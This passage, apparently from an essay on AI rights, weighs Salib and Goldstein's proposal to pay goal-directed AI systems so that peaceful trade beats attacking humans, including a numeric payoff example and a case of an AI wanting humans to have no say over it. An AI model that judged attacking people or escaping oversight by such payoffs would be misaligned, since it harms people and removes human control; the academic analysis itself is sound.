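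Salib and Goldstein can reply that their proposal is meant for systems that pursue goals of their own. A system with no goals would gain nothing by attacking people, so nobody would need to offer it a reason not to. The goals that would make an AI dangerous would also give it a reason to trade. An AI that wanted computing power, for example, could steal it or buy it.

This reply works for goals that more resources would advance, but not for every dangerous goal. If an AI wanted humans to have no say over what it did, it couldn't buy that with a salary, and it might still gain by attacking. The gains from trade also have to be large enough. If trade added only 0.5 to each side's result in the example, peace would give the AI 3.5, and attacking would still be better for it.

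Paying an AI also raises the question of who gets the money, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If the AI ran a company, known as an algorithmic corporation, the company would receive the payment. An AI clerk whose only goal was to get every form filled in could run such a company, and it would have a reason to earn money if spending it got more forms filled in.
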